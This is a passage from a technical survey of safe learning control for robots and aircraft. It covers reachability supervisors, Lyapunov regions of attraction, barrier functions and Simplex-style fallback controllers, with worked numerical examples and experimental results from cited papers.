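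The theorem doesn't identify the value at which the supervisor should act. The supervisor could compute the probability that at least one suitable value remains and intervene when that probability drops too low. But this requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 at a time. For their flights, they checked only the current state, which took less computation.

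The faster check calculates the probability, given all measurements so far, that the disturbance at the present state lies within the interval used for the safe set. It is useful because recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes. Suppose the interval was based on an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If new readings move the average to 1.5, the probability drops from 95 to 68 percent. When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the supervisor takes over even if V is still positive.

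Between recalculations, a surprising reading moves the estimated average but doesn't increase the estimated uncertainty, which depends only on where the machine has taken measurements. Old readings can also make the estimate wrong after conditions change. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older readings count for less.

### The quadrotor and the fan

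Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on small quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height. The safety calculation used two state variables, height and vertical speed, and treated contact with the floor or with a ceiling at 2.8 metres as failure. A simple learner adjusted the weights of a linear controller by trial and error.

In the first test, all the weights started at zero and the quadrotor started in mid-air, so it fell. At the edge of the safe set, the supervisor commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The two controllers alternated there for a while, which slowed learning because the supervisor's commands gave little information about the learner's own. After about 40 seconds the learner made the quadrotor climb, and after 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed the target. It never crashed. This test used a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5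 m/s² and did not check whether that range was accurate.

The second test added the Gaussian process and the check. The first safe set computed from flight data used only 10 seconds of measurements and was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of their interval, and the supervisor kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A new set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the first but larger than the original conservative set. The check triggered no interventions after that.

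For the third test, they placed a fan on the floor and switched it on after about 45 seconds. The quadrotor had never encountered such a disturbance, and the assumed disturbance range was ±2 m/s². It struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check it detected the mismatch near the floor, climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The comparison is good evidence for the check, because the supervisor without it crashed even though it also had a value function and a safe controller. However, the fan pointed slightly upward, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, and the first mismatched readings came while there was still room to climb. A car that drives onto ice gets no such early warning, because the change is sudden. The check also guarantees only a limit on the probability that V will fall at the current moment, not on the probability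 of an eventual crash.

### Growing a region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, define safety more strictly. The machine must be able to avoid failure and return to a target state, such as a pendulum's upright position. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it achieves this. Their controller is a neural network, and changing its weights changes the region, so they verify each new version before using it.

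The verification uses a Lyapunov function v(x) of the machine's state, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The *decrease condition* requires every state in the region v(x) ≤ c, other than the target, to move in one time step to a state with a lower v. If it holds, a machine that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the target.

The machine's motion is partly unknown, so the next value of v is uncertain. A Gaussian process gives an upper limit for that value, which must be below the current one. For example, if v is 0.50 now and its predicted next value is 0.40, with 0.05 added for uncertainty, then the upper limit is 0.45 and v falls by at least 0.05.

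A computer can check only finitely many states, so the fall at each grid point has to be large enough to cover the states around it. Berkenkamp and colleagues require a fall of more than Lτ, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and

L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

L_v, L_f and L_π limit how quickly the Lyapunov function, the machine's motion and the controller's output can change from one point to the next. If L_v and L_f are 1 and L_π is 2, L is 4. With τ = 0.01 the margin is 0.04, and the state in the example passes. With τ = 0.02 the margin is 0.08 and the same state fails, although the machine has not changed. Very close to the target, v is smaller than the margin and cannot fall by that much, so the method relies there on an initial controller that is assumed to be safe.

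Learning then proceeds in a loop:

1. Train the controller to reduce its predicted cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with v ≤ c meets the condition.
3. Among the states and actions whose next state will stay within this region, choose the one with the most uncertain outcome and try it.
4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process and start again.

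If training makes the region smaller, the engineer can return to the previous controller. The region can grow even though all the data come from inside it, because data from near the edge also reduce the uncertainty just beyond it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the computed region always lies inside the true region and no experiment takes the machine out of the true region. For an idealised version of the loop, they also prove that exploration eventually finds everything it could safely find. The theorem assumes that the machine's motion and the controller change smoothly, that sensors measure the full state with limited noise, and that the engineer has a Lyapunov function, a safe initial controller and a known limit on how complicated the model's error is. It also assumes that the machine stays the same, so the guarantees would no longer hold if the machine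 were damaged during learning.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it back beyond a certain angle. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the network, which had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, controlled it far better than the initial controller and had a much larger region of attraction.

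The limits in the theorem were so cautious that they would have made learning slow, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used weaker ones in the experiment, setting the uncertainty to two standard deviations. These limits hold with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. A normally distributed quantity exceeds such a limit about 2.3 percent of the time, which would make the limits wrong at about 23 of 1,000 independent states. The real risk is smaller because neighbouring states have similar errors, but the theorem no longer bounds it.

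### Barrier functions

A supervisor that waits for the edge of the safe set intervenes abruptly. A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge, and the controller may choose only commands for which

ḣ ≥ −κh.

The constant κ sets how quickly h may shrink. Far from the edge, h is large and the condition allows almost any command, but h may not fall once it reaches 0 at the edge. At each time step, a small optimisation finds the permitted command closest to the learner's output.

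For the car, h = d − v²/6 can serve as a barrier function. With κ = 1 per second, the condition requires braking of at least 3(1 − h/v) m/s². At 10 m/s, the car may coast until it is 26.7 metres from the wall. If it is still travelling at 10 m/s when it is 20 metres away, it has to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and if it is still at that speed at 16.7 metres, it has to brake at 3 m/s². The supervisor based on the value function would not act before 16.7 metres.

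A controller with a barrier function no longer has to solve the game between control and disturbance, but engineers must first find the function, usually by deriving it from a nominal model. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, criticise a popular way of adding learning to such designs, which corrects the condition for model errors but keeps the original function, h. If the brakes can deliver only 1 m/s², no command satisfies the condition near the edge, however well the controller has learned the braking limit, because h itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues add that it is difficult to determine when the original function is no longer valid.

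### Monitoring a learned barrier

Engineers can also train a network to represent the barrier, but the network may be wrong. Cao, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) check this during use in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, which covers machines with random disturbances. For these machines, a *barrier certificate* is a function B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region, so it rises towards danger, whereas h falls. Within the region, its expected next value must not exceed its present value. If these conditions hold, a run that starts with B = 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever leaving the region.

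The first two properties are easy to build into the function, but the expected value depends on the machine's real behaviour, which may differ from the training data. The monitor therefore bets that B will rise, just as the martingales described earlier bet on small p-values. After each step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier changes. If B rises from 0.20 to 0.23 with a bet of 5, the wealth grows by 15 percent. A valid certificate makes the bets fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α during a run is at most α.

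This bet suits control systems better than the tests based on p-values do. The condition on B concerns the next value given everything so far, so the limit on false alarms holds even when successive readings are dependent.

On a test system with a valid certificate and α set to 5 percent, the monitor raised alarms in at most 0.9 percent of runs from any starting state. Cao and colleagues then invalidated a second system's certificate by adding a disturbance, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of a million runs. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but the system was not in danger, since none of the runs left the safe region.

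Another experiment used a pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. The disturbance was a rotation of the model's movement commands, a dead zone, or a constant force on the hand. Each test checked whether the arm left a permitted workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes. The alarm threshold either stayed at 10, rose to 10 from a lower value, or fell to 10 from a higher one.

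| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Rising from 3.7 | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Falling from 546 | 10% | 65 of 180 |

The low starting threshold prevented most of the exits. It also weakened the limit on false alarms, although no run without a fault raised an alarm. Most of the remaining exits came from faults that pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, so keeping the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 1 percent would require a threshold of 10,000, which would delay every alarm.

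Stopping the arm made it safer, but it completed 10 of the 180 tasks with the monitor, compared with 12 without it. An arm is safe once its brakes lock, but an aircraft in flight has no such state and would need a controller that can still fly it.

### An aircraft's flight envelope after damage

For an aircraft, the safe set corresponds roughly to its *flight envelope*, the combinations of speed, altitude, attitude and load in which it can fly without losing control or breaking. The manufacturer determines the envelope for the undamaged aircraft. Damage shrinks the envelope, so a pilot or controller that relies on the original one may enter a state from which the aircraft can't recover.

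Suppose an aircraft can normally fly level at 60 m/s or more, and damage to one wing removes a fifth of its maximum lift. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the minimum speed rises to 60/√0.8 = 67 m/s. The damage also makes the lift uneven, which rolls the aircraft. The ailerons have to counter this roll, and their force also grows with the square of speed. If they can just balance the roll at 80 m/s, the aircraft will roll over at any lower speed, even though it still has enough lift. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, the wings have to carry 1.41 times the weight, so the minimum rises to 95 m/s in this simplified model. A pilot who slowed to a normal approach speed of 75 m/s would lose control, although the aircraft had handled well until then.

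To re-estimate the envelope in flight, a computer has to estimate how the damaged aircraft responds to its controls, find the conditions in which the aircraft can still fly steadily, and work out the states from which it can return to those conditions. The last step is a reachability calculation. The F-15's Generation I system already did part of the first step by estimating stability and control derivatives from the aircraft's motion.

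The estimates are least reliable near the edge of the envelope, because the edge depends on maximum lift and full control movements, while gentle flight shows only how the aircraft responds to small commands. A pilot could measure the new minimum speed directly only by slowing down until the aircraft begins to stall or roll, which is what the envelope is meant to prevent. A cautious system would start with a small envelope around the present flight condition and enlarge it step by step, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues enlarge a region of attraction. This takes time, and a damaged aircraft may have little fuel or altitude left.

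The calculation also takes time. Fisac and colleagues needed about two seconds to recompute a safe set with two state variables, and an aircraft has many more. Engineers could compute envelopes for many kinds of damage in advance, and the aircraft could then use the closest match within seconds. But an unforeseen combination of failures might not resemble any of the stored cases.

### The cost of more state variables

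At 100 points per state variable, a grid over the quadrotor's height and vertical speed has 10,000 points, and a grid over six variables has a trillion. Describing the motion of a rigid aircraft takes twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, which would require 10²⁴ points. The grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues use to check the decrease condition grows in the same way. Halving its spacing to reduce their margin multiplies the number of points by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six.

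In 2017, Bansal and colleagues described several ways to make this calculation feasible for systems with many variables. Some systems split into smaller parts that share a few variables, and engineers can solve each part separately and combine the results exactly. This made the calculation possible for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. In other systems, engineers can treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller. Neural networks can also approximate the value function without a grid, although the early results covered only two and three variables. Such an approximation needs its own proof before anyone can rely on it.

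Whether a system can be split depends on the form of its equations, and damage can change that form. With a frozen stabilator, every pitch command also rolled the F-15, so a calculation that handled pitch and roll separately would have missed the main effect of the failure.

### The need for a safe start

The guarantees in this section apply only to a machine already inside the computed safe set. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor could start with an untrained learner because it had a precomputed safe controller and began in mid-air, well away from the floor. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needs an initial controller that works in at least a small region. They suggest designing it from the prior model, since most models are accurate near the target and less accurate further away.

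Engineers can usually arrange such a start for a new machine, but not for one that breaks during use. If a control surface jams in a steep turn, the aircraft may already be outside the safe set of its damaged version. The supervisor can still sensibly choose the command that raises V most, but there is then no proof that the aircraft will recover. A region computed before the damage may also no longer be safe, so the learner could explore dangerous states that the supervisor still treats as safe.

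### When no reliable model exists

Fisac and colleagues argue that any guarantee about a machine's future requires some knowledge of what governs its motion. With more recent methods, engineers have to supply less of this knowledge by hand.

Wang and colleagues train several neural networks on the same machine's data and use their average as the model. They widen the assumed error range in proportion to how much the networks disagree. They also let the range depend on the command, which makes the safe set less cautious. For example, if a car's brakes deliver between 60 and 100 percent of the commanded force, a command to slow at 5 m/s² produces between 3 and 5 m/s², and a command of 0 produces exactly 0. An error range that ignored the command would have to allow for a shortfall of 2 m/s² even while the car was coasting. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a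 small wheeled robot. The safe set is valid only if the real error stays within the assumed range, and disagreement between networks is an informal measure of that error. Networks trained only on dry roads may agree about an icy road and all be wrong.

*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that works directly from recorded states, commands and rates of change, without a trained model. An earlier version assumed a fixed limit on how quickly the machine's behaviour can vary from one state to another. For example, if a car brakes at 5 m/s² when travelling at 10 m/s, and braking changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, it will brake at no less than 4 m/s² at 15 m/s. But a single limit has to cover the most erratic part of the machine's behaviour, so it is too cautious everywhere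 else. The new method replaces the fixed limit with the local uncertainty of a Gaussian process.

Oh and colleagues measured how much of the true safe set each method recovered in two simulations. In the first, with 100 observations, the earlier method recovered 51 percent, even though they gave it a limit computed from the true motion. Their own method recovered 75 percent with a 90 percent guarantee. In the second, with 50 observations, the earlier method recovered 11 percent and theirs recovered 92 percent. Their method's result in the second simulation fell to 57 percent when they used a Gaussian process suited to rougher behaviour.

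The first simulation also shows that a guarantee covering all states together needs a wider margin. To be 90 percent sure that the limits were correct at all 15,129 combinations of state and command on the grid, Oh and colleagues had to allow 4.73 standard deviations, compared with the two that Berkenkamp and colleagues used. A version that also covers points between the grid points needed 6.45 and recovered 63 percent of the safe set. Both simulations had only two state variables and noise-free measurements, and the probabilities are correct only if the machine's motion fits the assumptions of the Gaussian process.

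*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns how many actions are still safe in each state, without modelling the motion. In the paper's simplest example, a spaceship hovers above the ground and can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. High up, several actions are safe. Lower down, only one is. Below that, no action can prevent a crash, even though the ship hasn't hit the ground yet. The number of safe actions decreases towards the edge of the safe set, so a learner can often infer where the edge is before crossing it.

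The learner starts with a guess, tries actions that seem safe but whose results are uncertain, and updates each state's estimate from that of the next state. Only failures provide a definite value, zero, which then spreads back to the states that led to them. In simulations, the estimates came close to the true safe set after 250 trials for a spaceship and 500 for a running robot. In both, 8 percent of the trials failed, or about 20 and 40 respectively. Most of the robot's failures occurred along an edge where the number of safe actions dropped suddenly rather than gradually. Heim and colleagues helped the learner by starting it near a known running pattern and tuning it with an inaccurate simulation. They recommend the method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small and medium-sized legged robots.

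## Switching to a trusted controller and retraining the network

Fisac and colleagues' learner made little progress when a supervisory controller took over to keep the quadrotor off the floor, because it learned little from steps it didn't fly itself. The methods in this section use a similar override, and some retrain the network during the override.

### The Simplex design

The override follows a design called the *Simplex architecture*, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, such as a neural network, with a simpler, verified fallback controller. A decision rule determines which of the two is in control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

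The fallback's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback, after taking over, will permanently keep the machine out of every failure state. It lies inside the safe set and is usually smaller, because the safe set allows for every control the machine has. If a rover is too close to a wall to stop but could still swerve, it is in the safe set but outside the recoverable region of a fallback that only brakes.

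An action is *recoverable* if the machine will still be in the recoverable region one time step later. The decision rule checks every action the network proposes and switches control to the fallback at the first unrecoverable one. A machine that starts in the region therefore stays there, because every action it takes is either recoverable or chosen by the fallback, whose actions keep it in the region by definition. As with Fisac and colleagues' supervisor, this holds no matter how the network's weights change.

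*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to test whether an action is recoverable. The paper's simulated rover can illustrate them. It drives at up to 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop at least 21 centimetres from any obstacle, including one centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensors. At full speed it needs 20 centimetres to stop, so it is in the recoverable region only if it is at least 41 centimetres from an obstacle. Suppose it is driving at full speed, 45 centimetres from an obstacle, and the decision rule checks every 0.1 seconds.

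1. **Shrink the region.** The engineer reduces the region by the furthest the state can move in one step, and the fallback takes over whenever the machine is outside the smaller region. The rover covers up to 8 centimetres per step, so the limit becomes 49 centimetres. The fallback takes over at 45 centimetres whatever the network proposes.
2. **Simulate one step.** If the network proposes full braking, the rover will be 37.8 centimetres away and moving at 0.64 m/s, a speed at which it needs only 33.8 centimetres. The action passes. If the network proposes to hold its speed, the rover will be 37 centimetres away but still need 41, so the action fails.
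3. **Compute every state the machine could reach.** This test is for machines whose motion is uncertain. If the wheels might slip by up to 3 centimetres, braking would leave the rover between 34.8 and 37.8 centimetres away, which still passes.

*Shielding* applies the same idea to systems with a finite number of states. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build a *shield* automatically from a specification and a model of the environment. The shield allows every action that leaves the system able to avoid violating the specification forever. A *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions before the network chooses, and a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the network has chosen it. If chance makes complete safety impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that are too unlikely to keep the system safe.

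Building a shield in advance requires analysing every action in every reachable state, which takes too long for large environments. For machines with continuous motion, no algorithm can find all the permissible actions in every case. A Simplex design avoids this problem by allowing only actions from which one particular fallback controller can recover.

### How Neural Simplex retrains the network

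In the original Simplex design, an unrecoverable action disabled the unverified controller until a person turned it back on. If it returned unchanged, it could make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues' version retrains the network in the meantime with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to collect as much reward as possible over time:

1. The network proposes an unrecoverable action, and the fallback takes over. The rejected action goes into a pool of training samples with a penalty.
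2. While the fallback controls the machine, the network continues to propose an action at every step. The machine doesn't execute these actions. A simulator computes the state that each would have led to and the reward it would have earned.
3. After every step, the learning algorithm updates the network using samples from the pool.
4. When a stricter condition holds, the network regains control with its new weights, and retraining stops until the next switch.

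For a state s, a proposed action a and the simulated next state s′, the reward is

r(s, a, s′) = a penalty if a is unrecoverable, and a task reward otherwise.

The rover lost 20,000 points for an unrecoverable action and earned 10,000 for reaching the target. For any other step, it lost 1 point plus 20 points per metre from the target. Five metres from the target, the penalty for an unrecoverable action therefore equalled that of about 200 ordinary steps.

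Two conditions govern the switching. The *forward condition* F(s, a) must be true for every unrecoverable action, and the *reverse condition* R(s) determines when the network may return:

- If the network is in control and F(s, a) is true, the fallback takes over.
- If the fallback is in control and R(s) is true, the network takes over.
- Otherwise, the same controller continues.

The rover's network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. If R were just the opposite of F, the network could regain control at the edge of the region and lose it one step later. In two other tests, the decision rule simulated the retrained network for ten steps and returned control only if none of the network's actions would trigger a switch.

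In reinforcement learning, a network usually learns that an action is dangerous by trying it. But a training sample contains only a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and a simulator can calculate the last two without the action being carried out. The rover's network can therefore learn that accelerating towards a wall is bad while the fallback controller brakes the rover. Phan and colleagues never trained the network on the fallback's actions, because it might then also have learned to perform the task as poorly as the fallback does.

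They found that retraining worked better when they kept the samples from the original training and added random noise to the network's proposed actions. The noise let the network explore more widely without risk because the machine didn't execute those actions.

### Penalising unsafe actions or replacing them

Other methods replace an unsafe action with a safe one and train the network on the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. They trained networks for one million time steps with either of two learning algorithms, TRPO or DDPG, and then tested every network from the same 1,000 random starting states. A test run ended at the first unrecoverable action, or after 500 steps if there was none.

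| Training sample after an unrecoverable action | Runs that ended in an unrecoverable action | Average length, TRPO | Average length, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback's action | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 steps | 15 steps |
| A random recoverable action | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2 steps | 14 steps |
| The network's own action, penalised | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps | 500 steps |

A likely explanation is that a network trained on the replacement actions never receives a sample in which its own bad action has a bad result. If a hard push to the right is always unrecoverable, the training data contain only gentler pushes, and the network must estimate the value of a hard push from those. The fallback controller prevents a wrong estimate from causing a failure during training, but it is not active in the test.

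The difference is extreme, but the methods differed in more than the training sample. After a penalised action, the fallback safely ended the episode, so the network also lost all later reward, whereas after a replaced action the episode continued. Each method also had only one training run per algorithm, and reinforcement learning results can vary greatly between runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that training on replacements should suit algorithms that can learn from actions they didn't choose, but DDPG, which can, also failed.

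A much larger study supports penalties. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 networks on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking, with ten random seeds for each setting. Among the methods that kept the system safe during training, penalising the network whenever the monitor intervened worked best. But networks trained without a monitor and penalised for actual violations did at least as well overall, so using a safety override during training doesn't necessarily produce a better network.

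Hamilton and colleagues also found that some networks came to depend on the monitor. In two-dimensional docking, networks trained without a penalty succeeded in 92 percent of tests with the monitor on and 34 percent with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73 and 46 percent. In three-dimensional docking, penalised networks did equally well with the monitor on or off. The study didn't test Neural Simplex, so it supports using penalties but not simulated samples.

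### The rover and the artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues' rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 round obstacles. After training the network for five million steps, they ran the rover from 10,000 random positions. The trusted controller took over in 456 runs and drove for 70,974 steps, an average of about 16 seconds in each of those runs. The network received one update for each of these steps. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting states at several stages of retraining.

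| Training | Reached the target | Unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 million more steps of initial training instead | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Retraining was far more efficient than extending the initial training because it concentrated on states where the network had nearly acted unsafely. Each stage of retraining made the network safer, although the rover ran out of time more often at first. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the corrections would work with a different obstacle layout. Even the final network would need the fallback in about one run in 125.

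The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously, and the controller can't take back a dose, so the fallback turns off the pump. To test a dose, the simulator runs with the pump off until glucose begins to rise, and checks that glucose never fell below 4 mmol/L.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. Before retraining, it took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs; afterwards it took none, and its average reward was 2.9 times as high. The fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 retraining runs and in none of the next 9,600. They report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 switches and an update at every step. The guarantee covers only low glucose. With the pump off, glucose rises, and this fallback cannot lower it.

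### Learning on a walking robot

All of these tests took place in simulation, but later work used real robots. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) continued to train a four-legged robot's network while the robot walked. They measured safety with a number that is 0 at the target state and 1 at the edge of the permitted region. The fallback controller took over when this number reached 0.65 and kept control for ten steps.

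The length of this hold follows from a proof that the fallback reduces a measure of the remaining error to at most β times its previous value at every step. If β is 0.8 and the measure must fall from 0.5 to 0.05, the fallback needs 11 steps to guarantee the drop, because 0.8¹¹ is the first power of 0.8 below the required ratio of 0.1.

In tests by Cao, Mao and colleagues, a walking robot left its safety limits when it had no fallback controller, whether its network stayed frozen or kept learning. Adding the fallback kept it within those limits from the first run. After 20 runs of 15 seconds each, the researchers turned the fallback off, and the robot still walked safely.

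They trained the network on the fallback's actions, the approach that failed on the pendulum. This may have worked because the robot's network had already been trained in simulation and a fixed model-based controller supplied part of each command, whereas the pendulum networks started from scratch. Nobody has compared the two kinds of sample on the same robot.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, criticise earlier designs, including Neural Simplex, for assuming that the fallback controller is always safe. A fallback based on a model of dry ground may fail on ice. Whenever the fallback in *Real-DRL* takes over, it updates its model from the latest sensor readings and computes a new control law for the current state. It takes over before the robot reaches its safety limits, leaving a buffer for delays in computing, communication and the motors.

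The network learns from both the fallback's samples and its own, in proportions that depend on the danger. In one setting, a batch of five samples contains three from the fallback when the safety measure is 0.6, and five when it is 1.

In a simulation with uneven ground and ice, a robot using Neural Simplex hit an obstacle after reaching two of four waypoints. Real-DRL reached all four in 45 seconds, and its fallback controller alone took 56 seconds. Mao and colleagues report one result per method, so the comparison doesn't show how often each would fail. On a real robot, their system also withstood combinations of kicks, side pushes, a dropped load of about 4 pounds and a communication fault.

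### Safety filters that move their switching point

These designs switch at a boundary that engineers set in advance, but other systems switch when the neural network seems unreliable. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) built such a switch for a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video. It changed to a simple rule if conditions on the internet connection looked unfamiliar three times in a row or, in other versions, if five separately trained neural networks disagreed. A bad choice only makes a video pause or look worse, so the switch didn't need a recoverable region.

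In 2026, two groups combined the approaches by using measured error or confidence to set how early a safety filter intervenes. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) worked with cars that navigate by camera images. Such images have too many inputs to compute the safe set exactly, so they trained a network to predict a safety value for each action. An ordinary filter switches to the fallback when this value falls below a fixed threshold.

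The ACoFi method checks each prediction one step later and records how much the prediction overestimated safety. It then raises the threshold for accepting an action by a high percentile of these errors, adjusting the percentile with the rule of Gibbs and Candès. Suppose the base threshold is 0.1 and an action has a predicted value of 0.5. If recent overestimates have been about 0.2, the threshold is 0.3 and the action passes. If they grow to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the fallback controller takes over.

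In the first test, a simulated car drove around two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues then varied its speed and steering at random, a change the predictor had never encountered. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Varying speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
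| Varying steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A step counts as unsafe here if the predicted safety value is too low. The table therefore measures safety with the same imperfect predictor that the filter uses, and doesn't count collisions.

In a harder test, where a car drove among fixed and movable obstacles, the filters reduced unsafe steps but also the number of goals the car reached. Without a filter, the car reached 5.9 goals per run and had 287 unsafe steps out of 1,000. With a fixed threshold, it reached 1.2 goals and had 140 unsafe steps. With ACoFi at its most cautious setting, it reached 0.8 goals and had 20 unsafe steps. Both filters left the fallback in control more than 40 percent of the time.

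*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) adjusts a safety filter to the confidence of a network driving a simulated race car. Confidence depends on how well an autoencoder can rebuild the network's inputs. The filter is a barrier function that limits how much of its remaining clearance the car may lose in one step, to 55 percent when confidence is high and 8 percent when it is low.

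The filter was tested on tracks with sharper corners than those in training, with 60 laps per method. The tyre friction was then lowered from 1.05 to 0.6, and the filter was not given the new value.

| Filter | Crashes, normal friction | Lap time | Crashes, low friction | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious (8%) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (55%) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
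| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The confidence-based filter was as safe as the cautious filter and slightly faster, but the autoencoder can't measure friction. Borquez and Fisac explain that confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and that those corners happened to be where low friction was most dangerous. On an icy stretch of a familiar track, confidence could stay high and the filter could remain permissive.

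### Guarantees for every step and guarantees on average

A Simplex design guarantees that the machine never enters a failure state, however bad the network is, provided the design's assumptions hold. Borquez and Fisac's filter has the same kind of guarantee at normal friction, because each of its settings is safe there. At low friction it has no guarantee, only experimental evidence from 60 laps without a crash.

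ACoFi guarantees that, over a long run, the share of steps in which the network's action leads to too low a safety value is at most a chosen rate plus a term that shrinks with time. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. In the first test, they chose a rate of 20 percent. If the working error level also starts at 20 percent, the theorem allows about 137 such steps in a run of 600, but the car had fewer than three. The theorem therefore explains little of the good result. Because it limits only the average, it would also hold if all the bad steps came in a row just before a crash. It also does not guarantee that the fallback is safe, since the fallback is itself a learned controller.

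### When a hard guarantee fails

The guarantee of Neural Simplex holds only if its model is accurate. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the rover may not stop in time. Retraining can't correct this error, because the simulator that checks the actions also produces the training samples. The network would learn to drive at full speed up to a boundary that is in the wrong place.

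The decision rule also needs the machine's true state as input. Phan and colleagues assume that it has this, and that no obstacle extends more than a centimetre into the gaps between the rover's sensors. Their smallest obstacle had a radius of 25 centimetres, but a thin chair leg could violate the assumption. The artificial pancreas received an exact figure for the insulin under the patient's skin, which a real device would have to estimate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception, using a simple, verifiable method to check what a learned one detects.

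The system also needs a fallback that works in its present situation. A rover can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft can't. The F-15's conventional control laws were a reliable fallback only because the damage was simulated. The fallback also has to be ready immediately. Cao, Mao and colleagues run theirs alongside the network at all times, because the system could lose control while waiting for the fallback to compute its first command.

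One response is to have several fallback controllers. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a path-following robot more than one and construct their safe regions during use, according to the conditions. This can let the network operate in more states than a single fallback would, but it adds switches between fallbacks, which must also be safe.

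Frequent switching can't cause a failure in the idealised design, because the machine stays inside the recoverable region at every step. Phan and colleagues therefore treat the condition for returning control to the network as a question of performance. But on a real machine, a handover takes time and may cause a jolt. Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can also make the machine oscillate, even if each controller is stable alone. The rover's 81-centimetre limit and the walking robot's ten-step hold both reduce the number of switches.

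*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the abrupt handover with a weighted average of the network's and the fallback controller's commands. This makes the change smoother, but an average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, averaging them with equal weights can steer the machine into the post.

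## Proving in advance which weight updates are safe

A fallback controller can keep a machine safe even while the network it supervises forgets safe behavior, but the machine's safety then depends entirely on the controller. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) warn in *SAFEADAPT* that overrides such as shielding may hide this forgetting instead of preventing it.

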